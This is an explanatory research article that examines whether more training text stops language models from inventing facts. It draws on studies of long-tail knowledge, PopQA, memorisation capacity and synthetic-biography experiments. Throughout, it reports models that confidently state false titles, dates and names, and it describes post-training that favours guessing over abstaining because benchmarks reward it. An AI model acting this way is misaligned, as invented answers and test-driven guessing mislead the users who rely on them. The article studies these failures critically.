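# Do larger training corpora stop language models from inventing facts they have not memorised?

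## What a model does when it lacks the fact it is asked for

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models answer a wide range of factual questions correctly, but they also give specific, plausible dates, names and titles that are false, in the same even tone. Most of the literature calls this hallucination or, more plainly, fabrication. Models get their facts from the text that developers train them on (the training corpus), so the obvious remedy is more text. Whether that works depends on what happens inside the model when it lacks a fact.

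Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes asking new models over about three years about the USTC Hackergame, an online hacking contest that a Linux user group at the University of Science and Technology of China has run every year since 2014. The contest's challenges have odd Chinese titles that few people outside it ever write down. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, described the contest and its format correctly. When asked for the challenges of each year, however, it gave the same list of invented titles for nine different years, including "Maze", "Calculator" and "Quantum Computing". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, listed about nineteen titles from the 2023 contest, all of which matched the official record.

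### Why there is always an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

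The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model works through the corpus, predicting each token in turn. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its network, to make the right token more likely. A model's size is its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, has 405 billion, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The procedure rewards predictions that match the text, and nothing in it labels a sentence as true or false.

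The last step of the computation explains why a model never comes up empty. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. So the model always assigns probability to some continuation, whether or not the corpus contained the fact. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and a model produces it only if training has made it a likely reply to that question.

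Training often leaves a model without the fact it is asked for, but the model can still produce a plausible answer. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are likely continuations of questions because the corpus contains many questions followed by answers. A model trained on thousands of birthdays has also learned what a birthday looks like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. OpenAI's accompanying article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), contrasts such facts with spelling and matching brackets, which follow patterns. Spelling errors disappear as models grow, but a birthday cannot be inferred from other facts, so a model can get it right only by having stored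 it or by luck.

A model can be calibrated and still invent facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a model that has no information about someone's birthday is calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But if it then draws a date and states it, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

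A way to tell correct answers from wrong ones would help, but this is a different property from calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call it discrimination. They imagine a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for deciding which answers to withhold. They also simulate a more realistic model that is well calibrated and wrong on a quarter of its answers. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, which gives developers an obvious reason not to do this.

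### Where the missing fact went

Here, a memorised fact is one the model can state correctly without documents or search. A model can fail to memorise a fact in different ways, and more training text affects some of these more than others.

Some facts are in no document. A private person's birthday may never have been made public, and next year's Hackergame titles do not exist yet. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the gap between a finite snapshot and a world that keeps producing facts as a separate source of fabrication. A newer corpus closes part of that gap, but new facts keep appearing after it is collected. Questions about things that never existed have no answer for any future corpus to supply.

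*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this last situation by asking models about 62,411 invented names and terms, which were made by recombining parts of real ones and had no match in a reference corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York. The six models given the full test differed widely in how often they answered instead of abstaining, from 7.3% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, a model of similar size.

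Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better only up to a point. When asked for the location of invented events and other entities, the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) answered 33% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 16%, but the 32-billion-parameter model answered 43% of the time. This comparison is of parameter counts, not amounts of training text, so it cannot show what a larger corpus would do. A low answer rate is also not purely an improvement, because the models that declined most on invented things also tended to decline more on common, real ones.

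Other facts are in the corpus, but the model has not stored them. The usual explanation is that these facts are rare. A small number of facts appear in a great many documents, while a very large number, which researchers call the long tail, appear in only a few. The standard description of this pattern is Zipf's law, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) states for words: a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Li assumes that knowledge on the web follows a similar curve and that each model has a frequency cutoff. On this account, a model memorises facts that appear more often than its cutoff but not rarer ones, and a model with more capacity has a lower cutoff.

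If facts follow Zipf's law, a larger corpus repeats the rare facts it already had but also adds new ones. Suppose the most common fact in a corpus appears a million times. The fact at rank 1,000 then appears a thousand times, and the fact at rank one million appears once. Rounding down, every fact from rank 500,001 to rank one million appears exactly once, and these make up half of all the distinct facts. If the corpus doubles, those facts appear two or three times each, which may be enough for a model to learn some of them. But a million new facts now appear once each, and they are again half of the total. Facts that appear once do shrink as a share of all mentions, but slowly, from about 3.6% to 2.4% if the top fact's count goes from a million to a billion. The calculation assumes an endless supply of ever rarer facts, which real corpora only approximate. Still, *Tracing the Scientific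 Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), summing up earlier experiments, reports that larger models continue to do much better on common knowledge than on rare knowledge.

Jung and Gonen's results suggest that models respond to questions about rare concepts much as they do to questions about non-existent ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.78) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.31).

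The remaining possibility is that the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four separate questions about it, two in the direction of the original passage and two reversed. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Letting them generate intermediate reasoning before answering cut the failures to 11–12%.

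Rarity also matters here, but in Gemini 3 Pro it affected recall more than encoding. The model had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63% of the rare and 85% of the popular. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar gap between storage and recall in an experiment that added facts to a model one after another. Facts that the model had learned from repeated statements and could no longer produce still kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a sentence stating the fact) that the original training had given them. Training on another trillion tokens may not fix failures like these. Developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data, so the 95–98% cannot be assumed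 to hold for Hackergame titles.

The real titles exist, but GPT-4o's invented list alone cannot show whether they were absent from its training corpus, present but not stored, or stored but inaccessible.

### Two readings of the nineteen titles

Li thinks that some change in training between May 2024 and February 2025 led models to learn the Hackergame write-ups. That is plausible, but the developers do not publish enough to identify the change. It could have been more text, more parameters, more copies of the same write-ups, or some mixture of these.

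Suppose more training text made the difference. One explanation is that scale cures fabrication: the model invented titles because it lacked them, and stopped once it had them. Another is that scale only shifts fabrication to more obscure facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have got the Hackergame right because it now knew that contest, but it would still have invented a list for a more obscure one. Both explanations predict the nineteen titles, so testing successive models on a single contest cannot distinguish them.

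The other models in Li's comparison suggest that the first reading is too simple. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from April 2026, correctly gave 2014 as the contest's first year but then invented the challenges. Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, gave mostly real titles but put some in the wrong year and dated the start of the contest to 2018. A far older model, from March 2023, responded that it had no specific knowledge. Li thinks vendors choose whether a model refuses or invents, and that this choice is separate from how much the model has stored. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that most gains in factual accuracy across the field have come from encoding more facts, not from making models better at recognising what they don't know.

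### Counting what went wrong

The two readings come apart once one counts the right things. Put the same 100 questions to two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 80 |
| False answers | 45 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 40% | 80% |
| False answers ÷ all questions | 45% | 15% |
| False answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 75% | 75% |

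Model B has memorised twice as many of the facts as Model A, so it invents a third as many answers to these questions. But when B lacks a fact, it invents an answer three times out of four, just as A does. On 100 new questions that neither model could answer, each would give about 75 false answers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate, shown in the last row, as i / (p + i + a), where i counts incorrect answers, p partially correct ones and a abstentions. OpenAI instead uses the term for false answers as a share of all questions. Jung and Gonen use it for the share of responses that are not abstentions, which makes sense for a test on which no answer can be right.

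The choice of fraction also matters with real models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate by Jackson and colleagues' formula is 99%, compared with 33% for the newer one. Hardly any of that difference can come from the newer model knowing more, since it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

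Developers might be slow to train models to abstain more often because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best policy under that rule, since even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than "I don't know". Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers, can therefore encourage guessing if they tune the model to do well on such tests.

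### A strong and a weak hypothesis

In its strong form, the claim that more data solves the problem is that enough training text ends fabrication. OpenAI discusses a version of the argument for this, which says that a model that is 100% accurate never hallucinates, so raising accuracy will eliminate hallucination. The premise is trivially true, but OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have answers no one could determine. This does not fully refute the strong form, since a larger corpus might in principle also teach a model to decline such questions.

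A proof that some rate of false answers remains at every corpus size would count against the claim that enough training text stops models from inventing facts, provided the proof's assumptions fit real models. So would a kind of question on which fabrication shows no sign of falling as corpora grow. A current model that fabricates doesn't refute the claim, because a defender can always ask for more text.

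The weak form of the hypothesis holds only that more data makes fabrication rarer. Model B supports it if false answers are measured as a share of all questions, but not if they are measured as a share of the questions the model cannot answer. A fair test would enlarge the corpus while keeping the number of parameters, the repetitions of each fact and the post-training constant, then ask each model the same questions. If the number of false answers did not fall, that would count against the weak hypothesis. Even a clear fall would not show that users encounter fewer false answers in practice, because people who find that a model handles their easy questions may start asking it harder ones.

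## Trivia questions matched to their training documents

Testing whether more text helps requires knowing how much text about each answer a model has already seen. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted that text for models whose training corpora are public. Much of the later work on rare facts builds on their results.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

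Kandpal and colleagues took factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and looked for training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found them using entity linking, in which a program uses the context of each name to match it to a database entry, such as the one for Dante Alighieri. Searching for the names alone would not work well, because different things can share a name and many have more than one. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. It produced a list of documents for each entity, so the researchers could count the relevant documents for a question by comparing two lists.

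The counts are approximate. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. For example, a document can name the Chrysler Building and its architect without saying that it was the tallest brick building in the world. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that give the answer.

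Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM is a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo, another open family, and on Natural Questions.

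The fame of a person or place does not seem to explain by itself how accurately models answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone did not correlate with accuracy. Questions about rare facts also don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents.

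These figures measure accuracy, so they do not separate refusals from invented answers. Refusals are unlikely, though, because each prompt began with four answered questions. The researchers discarded questions with no relevant documents because they thought most of these came from entity-linking errors. Their results therefore don't cover facts missing from the corpus.

### Removing the documents

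A correlation across questions can have a hidden cause, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of these questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest.

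The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, with little difference between them.

This supports a causal claim because both models answer the same questions, so wording, difficulty and type of answer cannot explain the drop. However, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but this does not separate the effect of removing those documents from the effect of shorter training. A third model trained after deleting a random 30% of the corpus would have done so.

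The experiment is also more informative about common facts than about rare ones. It shows that models needed the documents about well-covered facts. Accuracy on obscure facts was already so low that it could hardly fall, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain from ten more documents about one of them.

### How large a model would have to be

Another way to improve recall is to keep the corpus and enlarge the model. For Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of its size:

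accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, so each tenfold increase in model size adds b percentage points to accuracy. The fit was very close (R² = 0.98). If the trend continued, matching the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and the required size varies between model families and sets of questions. Either figure makes it impractical to reach that accuracy by enlarging models alone.

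The estimate assumes that a trend observed over a roughly 300-fold range of model sizes will continue as models grow thousands or millions of times larger. It also assumes that developers will keep training models the way BLOOM was trained, and that models answer without reasoning first. The target may also be too high, because the people in the comparison could see the text that contained the answer.

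Later work suggests that the training method matters a great deal. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own study material from a set of documents, then trained them on it. Models with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 66% on the SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the documents themselves. An 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on a trillion generated tokens outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions.

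The strongest recent models also do far better on little-read Wikipedia pages than the 2022 trend might suggest. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had encoded when it reasoned before answering, 20 points more than when it didn't. But a fact on a little-read page may appear in hundreds of other documents, and neither team repeated the original test on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. The trend within a single model family may well still hold. Li cites this trend to support estimating the size of closed models from the obscure facts they know.

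### Popularity as a substitute for the count

Counting documents takes a lot of computing, and outsiders can't do it when the corpus is secret. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly views of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by inserting entries from the Wikidata database into templates such as "Who was the director of …?" They also used EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues had made from Wikidata to test search systems in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?"

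Popularity predicted accuracy for almost every type of question, and more strongly for larger models. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a 6-billion-parameter model was right 15% of the time, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 davinci-003, a much larger model, 19%. These scores probably include some lucky guesses. For example, a model can often infer a nationality from a name, or get some questions about colour right by always answering "red".

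Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale does little to improve recall of rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues thought that it helps substantially. They disagree less than it seems, because if accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, it might rise by only a few points over the range of models in PopQA's test, which is easily read as either slow progress or none. The two teams also defined rarity differently.

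In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures of rarity. They labelled the Wikipedia passages that mention each entity, even indirectly (as in "the team"), and then trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia. The number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted PopQA accuracy better than page views did. Larger models trained on the same text did better on pairs that shared at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer pairs. The models are tiny by current standards, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

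### Repeating old facts or adding new ones

On these results, enlarging a corpus helps more when the added documents repeat facts already in it than when they introduce new ones. Models answer more accurately as more documents cover a fact, and they are usually wrong about a new fact that appears in only one or two documents.

But a fact has to be repeated far more often for accuracy to improve much. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of matching documents went from ten to 10,000, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, if a corpus grew fivefold and every fact's count grew with it, accuracy would rise by only about 7 points. Kandpal and colleagues likewise expected small gains from a fivefold increase. The calculation also assumes that the model has enough parameters to store the extra facts.

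Collecting text from a different source may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for the same TriviaQA questions in five corpora from different sources. The rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their small models and others of similar size on PopQA, and the comparison gives a rough idea of the effect of training on far more text. Their corpus had 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of the number used to train OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

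| Model | All PopQA questions | Questions whose subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt (up to 1 billion parameters) | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on a much larger corpus, was nearly twice as accurate overall. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to rare facts, which is evidence that more text can help with them. However, the model still failed to answer 86% of the questions correctly. The corpora also contain different kinds of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Since PopQA's subjects have Wikipedia pages, much of the benefit probably came from more mentions of facts already in Wikipedia.

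A fact's frequency in the training data does not fully determine whether a model recalls it. During training, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model learned some facts that had appeared in its training data ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared over a thousand times. Still, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong link between frequency and recall in OLMo, across several languages and from early in training.

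### Training on the rare answers directly

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to improve recall of rare facts by changing the training method. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus contains "Brand A's shoes are red" a thousand times more often than "Brand B's shoes are blue", a model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. If so, extra copies of common facts could make rare ones harder to recall.

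Their method first finds the false answers that a model tends to give to each type of question. It then trains the model to prefer the true answer, by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false))]) + λ × next-token loss

p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and p₀ is the same probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, while β and λ are settings the researchers choose. The first part falls when the true answer becomes more likely relative to the false one. This can happen merely because the false answer becomes less likely, which does not teach the model the truth. The second part, the ordinary loss on the question and its true answer, counters this. When Liu and colleagues left it out, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on PopQA fell from 13.1%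 to 9.7%.

With both parts, accuracy on PopQA rose sharply:

| Model | Before | After ordinary training on the same questions | After PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.4% | not reported | 63.4% |

However, Liu and colleagues trained the models on three copies of each PopQA question and answer, then tested them on PopQA. They do not mention holding any questions back. The results therefore show how well the models remembered those answers, not whether they became more reliable on other rare facts. For the two smaller Qwen models, ordinary training on the same material produced about two-thirds of the gain, so most of their improvement did not require the new method. Ordinary training made Llama 3 8B worse on PopQA, though it nearly doubled that model's accuracy on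 another set of questions.

Qwen3-14B's starting score of 19% is lower than the 25% that Mallen and colleagues reported for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model in 2022. The two teams used slightly different questions and prompts, but the scores show no sign of rapid progress on rare facts among models of this size.

Qwen3-14B still missed 37% of the questions after training. The paper's HR measure is a hit ratio, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the model's 50 leading candidates, so it does not measure how often the model answers falsely. Liu and colleagues also did not count abstentions. If abstentions were rare, false answers to the trained questions must have fallen a great deal. The effect on false answers to other questions is unknown. It matters because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning on obscure facts can encourage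 fabrication.

Other training methods can improve accuracy more on popular facts than on obscure ones. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes one that uses a text corpus to reward a model's reasoning steps. Across six models, it raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA and 12.3 points on the most popular quarter.

### Tracing wrong answers to their sources

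With open corpora, researchers can also try to trace a false answer to its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool that finds word-for-word matches between OLMo's responses and its training documents within seconds. A match suggests where the wording came from, but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, traced several kinds of false answer to different causes. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the corpus, so repeating it more often might help. When models wrote programs that used non-existent software packages, the false names often appeared in the corpus, so more text of the same sort could add more copies of the error. In other cases the corpus contained neither the truth nor the falsehood, and the model had overgeneralised from something else.

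*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's accuracy on questions based on its training documents with its accuracy on questions about events after its release. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 80–83% of the first kind right and about 44% of the second. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of that 44% must be guesswork. Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers removed any question about later events that one of their models had answered correctly without seeing the options.

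Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. The largest model's judgements were correct 80–84% of the time on material from the corpus, but only 53–55% of the time on later events. The researchers take this to mean that models can assess themselves reliably on what they have seen, but there is little sign here that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It had answered 80–83% of the corpus questions correctly, so approving every answer would have scored about as well as its own judgements. On later events, rejecting every answer would have scored about 56%, slightly better than the model's judgements.

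A model can supply fewer facts about a subject without a much larger share of its statements being false. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 subjects, divided into three popularity groups by the number of Wikidata statements about each. GPT-5.4 supplied 24% of the expected facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, but similar shares of its statements were correct, at 76% and 79%. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V3.2, with 51% of its statements correct for the least popular group and 63% for the most popular.

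## Models trained on invented biographies and on a knowledge graph

With a public corpus, researchers can only estimate how often a fact appears, and deleting the documents that mention it also removes everything else in them. Several teams have therefore built small training corpora from biographies of invented people or from a knowledge graph. They know every fact in these corpora, how often each one appears, and which facts the model never saw. This lets them study separately how much a model of a given size can store and how often it must see a fact to store it, two limits that are hard to tell apart with web data.

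### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. The employer determines the city of work. A program draws the other five values at random, so they are arbitrary facts, like a real birthday, and a model can't work out one from another. For every biography, the program picks one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute, fills it in and shuffles the six sentences.

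The researchers measured stored knowledge in bits. Choosing among n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a university from a list of 300 takes about 8. A model that has narrowed the university down to two candidates gets credit for about 7 of them. Multiplying the possibilities for pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field and employer gives the content of one biography, leaving out the name:

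log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and their depth and width made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call these appearances exposures rather than epochs (passes through the corpus), because a single pass through a web corpus might include the name of the US capital a million times.

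A model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for about 4.2 million people, or 21 million separate facts at five per person. Storing their names as well reduces the number of people to about 3.8 million, and with only 100 exposures that number roughly halves. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

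Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training on random tokens, which have no grammar or other pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences and calculated how many bits of the data each model had stored. The total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

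The two estimates measure different things, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences, which their estimate leaves out. Both estimates come from small models, but Li uses the resulting range of 2 to 4 bits to judge the size of released models.

Once the random data exceeded a model's capacity, the model could store only part of each sequence on average. When the data far exceeded capacity, the total amount stored also fell. In one set of runs, a model stored about 3.6 million bits of most data sets but only 2.0 million bits of the largest, which had 8 million sequences. The paper's training settings imply that the model saw each of those sequences about 256 times. Morris and colleagues expect it would have stored more with further training.

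When trained on more real web text than they had capacity to store, the models started to do better on passages they had never seen, but stored less about each passage they had seen. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. More text can therefore make a model better at predicting language but worse at reproducing details from a given page. Whether this applies to a birthday depends on how many pages mention it. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that many documents repeat, because the researchers removed duplicate passages from their data.

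### Facts that go unlearned despite spare capacity

A model may have the capacity to store a fact and still not learn it. Each time the fact appears, training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the model more likely to reproduce it. Training on other text then changes them again, so one exposure may not be enough to make the right answer the most likely one.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured this with real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity, C, as the largest number of facts of which it could get at least 95% right. Capacity rose in proportion to model size. For a model of fixed size, it followed this curve:

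C = C* − α × exp(−β × number of passes)

C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The curve flattened after about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise facts to this standard. Each fact appeared once per pass, so the number of passes equalled the number of exposures.

Lu and colleagues then estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes, which they considered almost implausible in 2024. Models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro have since exceeded a trillion parameters. Showing a model each fact 100 times is harder, because many Wikidata entries concern things that few documents mention.

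The estimate also comes to about 67 parameters per fact, compared with fewer than 10 in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies at 100 exposures. Real names and numbers probably contain more information than a choice from a short list. Lu and colleagues also found that their models stored related facts inefficiently, with a fact and its reverse (the company's representative, and the representative's company) taking up about as much room as two unrelated facts.

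How many times a model must see a fact to learn it depends heavily on the rest of the corpus. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, invented 20,000 people whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. They mixed these biographies into educational web text to make a billion-token corpus, then trained a 42.5-million-parameter model on it. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. When they trained the same design on biographies alone, it learned many facts from far fewer exposures.

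If these people's details contain about as much information as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, all 20,000 biographies come to about a million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 85 million bits. The web text also uses some of that capacity, so this isn't a clean test of a model with capacity to spare. But it is closer to ordinary pretraining than the other experiments, and even here a single mention was almost never enough.

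Lu and Zhang mainly studied how to train models with less computation by rounding the numbers used in training to 4 bits. On the mixed corpus, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their prediction error on ordinary web text was only about 2% higher. Developers who monitor only that average error could easily miss a loss of rare facts.

Adding facts that appear too rarely to be learned can also make it harder for a model to learn others. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one-eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The models learned almost nothing about this second group. Their capacity for facts about the first group was also 20 times lower than when models trained on that group alone, even though training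 ran eight times as long so that they saw those facts just as often.

With 300 exposures, the loss shrank to a factor of three. It disappeared when the filler repeated the same 1,000 people. The harm therefore came from the endless new facts, not simply from diluting the useful text. This is an extreme case, because the useful and useless biographies looked exactly alike. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, the factor of 20 fell to two. A web address might serve the same purpose in real training data.

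### When guesses become confident

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a 44-million-parameter model as it learned similar biographies. They tested it on sentences about the same people in wordings it had not seen for those people, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

Learning went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are. When asked where someone was born, it spread its probability over the possible cities, as an ideal model with no information about individuals would. Its performance then plateaued for a long time. Finally, it began to connect particular people with their details. The middle phase lasted about 0.43 × N^0.81 training steps for N people, so doubling the population made it about 75% longer.

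During this plateau, the model was learning to use the name. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it has to combine the three parts of the name, look up what it has stored about him and bring the city to the end of the sentence. Its attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, do much of this. Until they do it properly, the correction the model receives for predicting a wrong city spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name.

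Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from an older one. When the older model had already passed its plateau, the new one had no plateau. Training on a fact before these patterns form may therefore have little lasting effect, so a model may fail to memorise a fact even when it has spare capacity.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Common facts can therefore help a model learn rare ones, by giving it practice at retrieving facts. But they can also reduce how much a model memorises. When Lu and colleagues trained models on two kinds of fact at once, raising the frequency of one made the models memorise less of the other. The two effects may occur at different stages, with repetition speeding up the start of learning and competition for the model's capacity mattering later.

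Before the third phase, when the model was tested on people who were not in its training corpus, it gave each possible birthplace roughly the probability it had in the population. As it learned about the people in the corpus, it also began to give high probabilities to false details about people it had never seen. Its predictions for those unseen people became worse than those of a model with no information about any individual.

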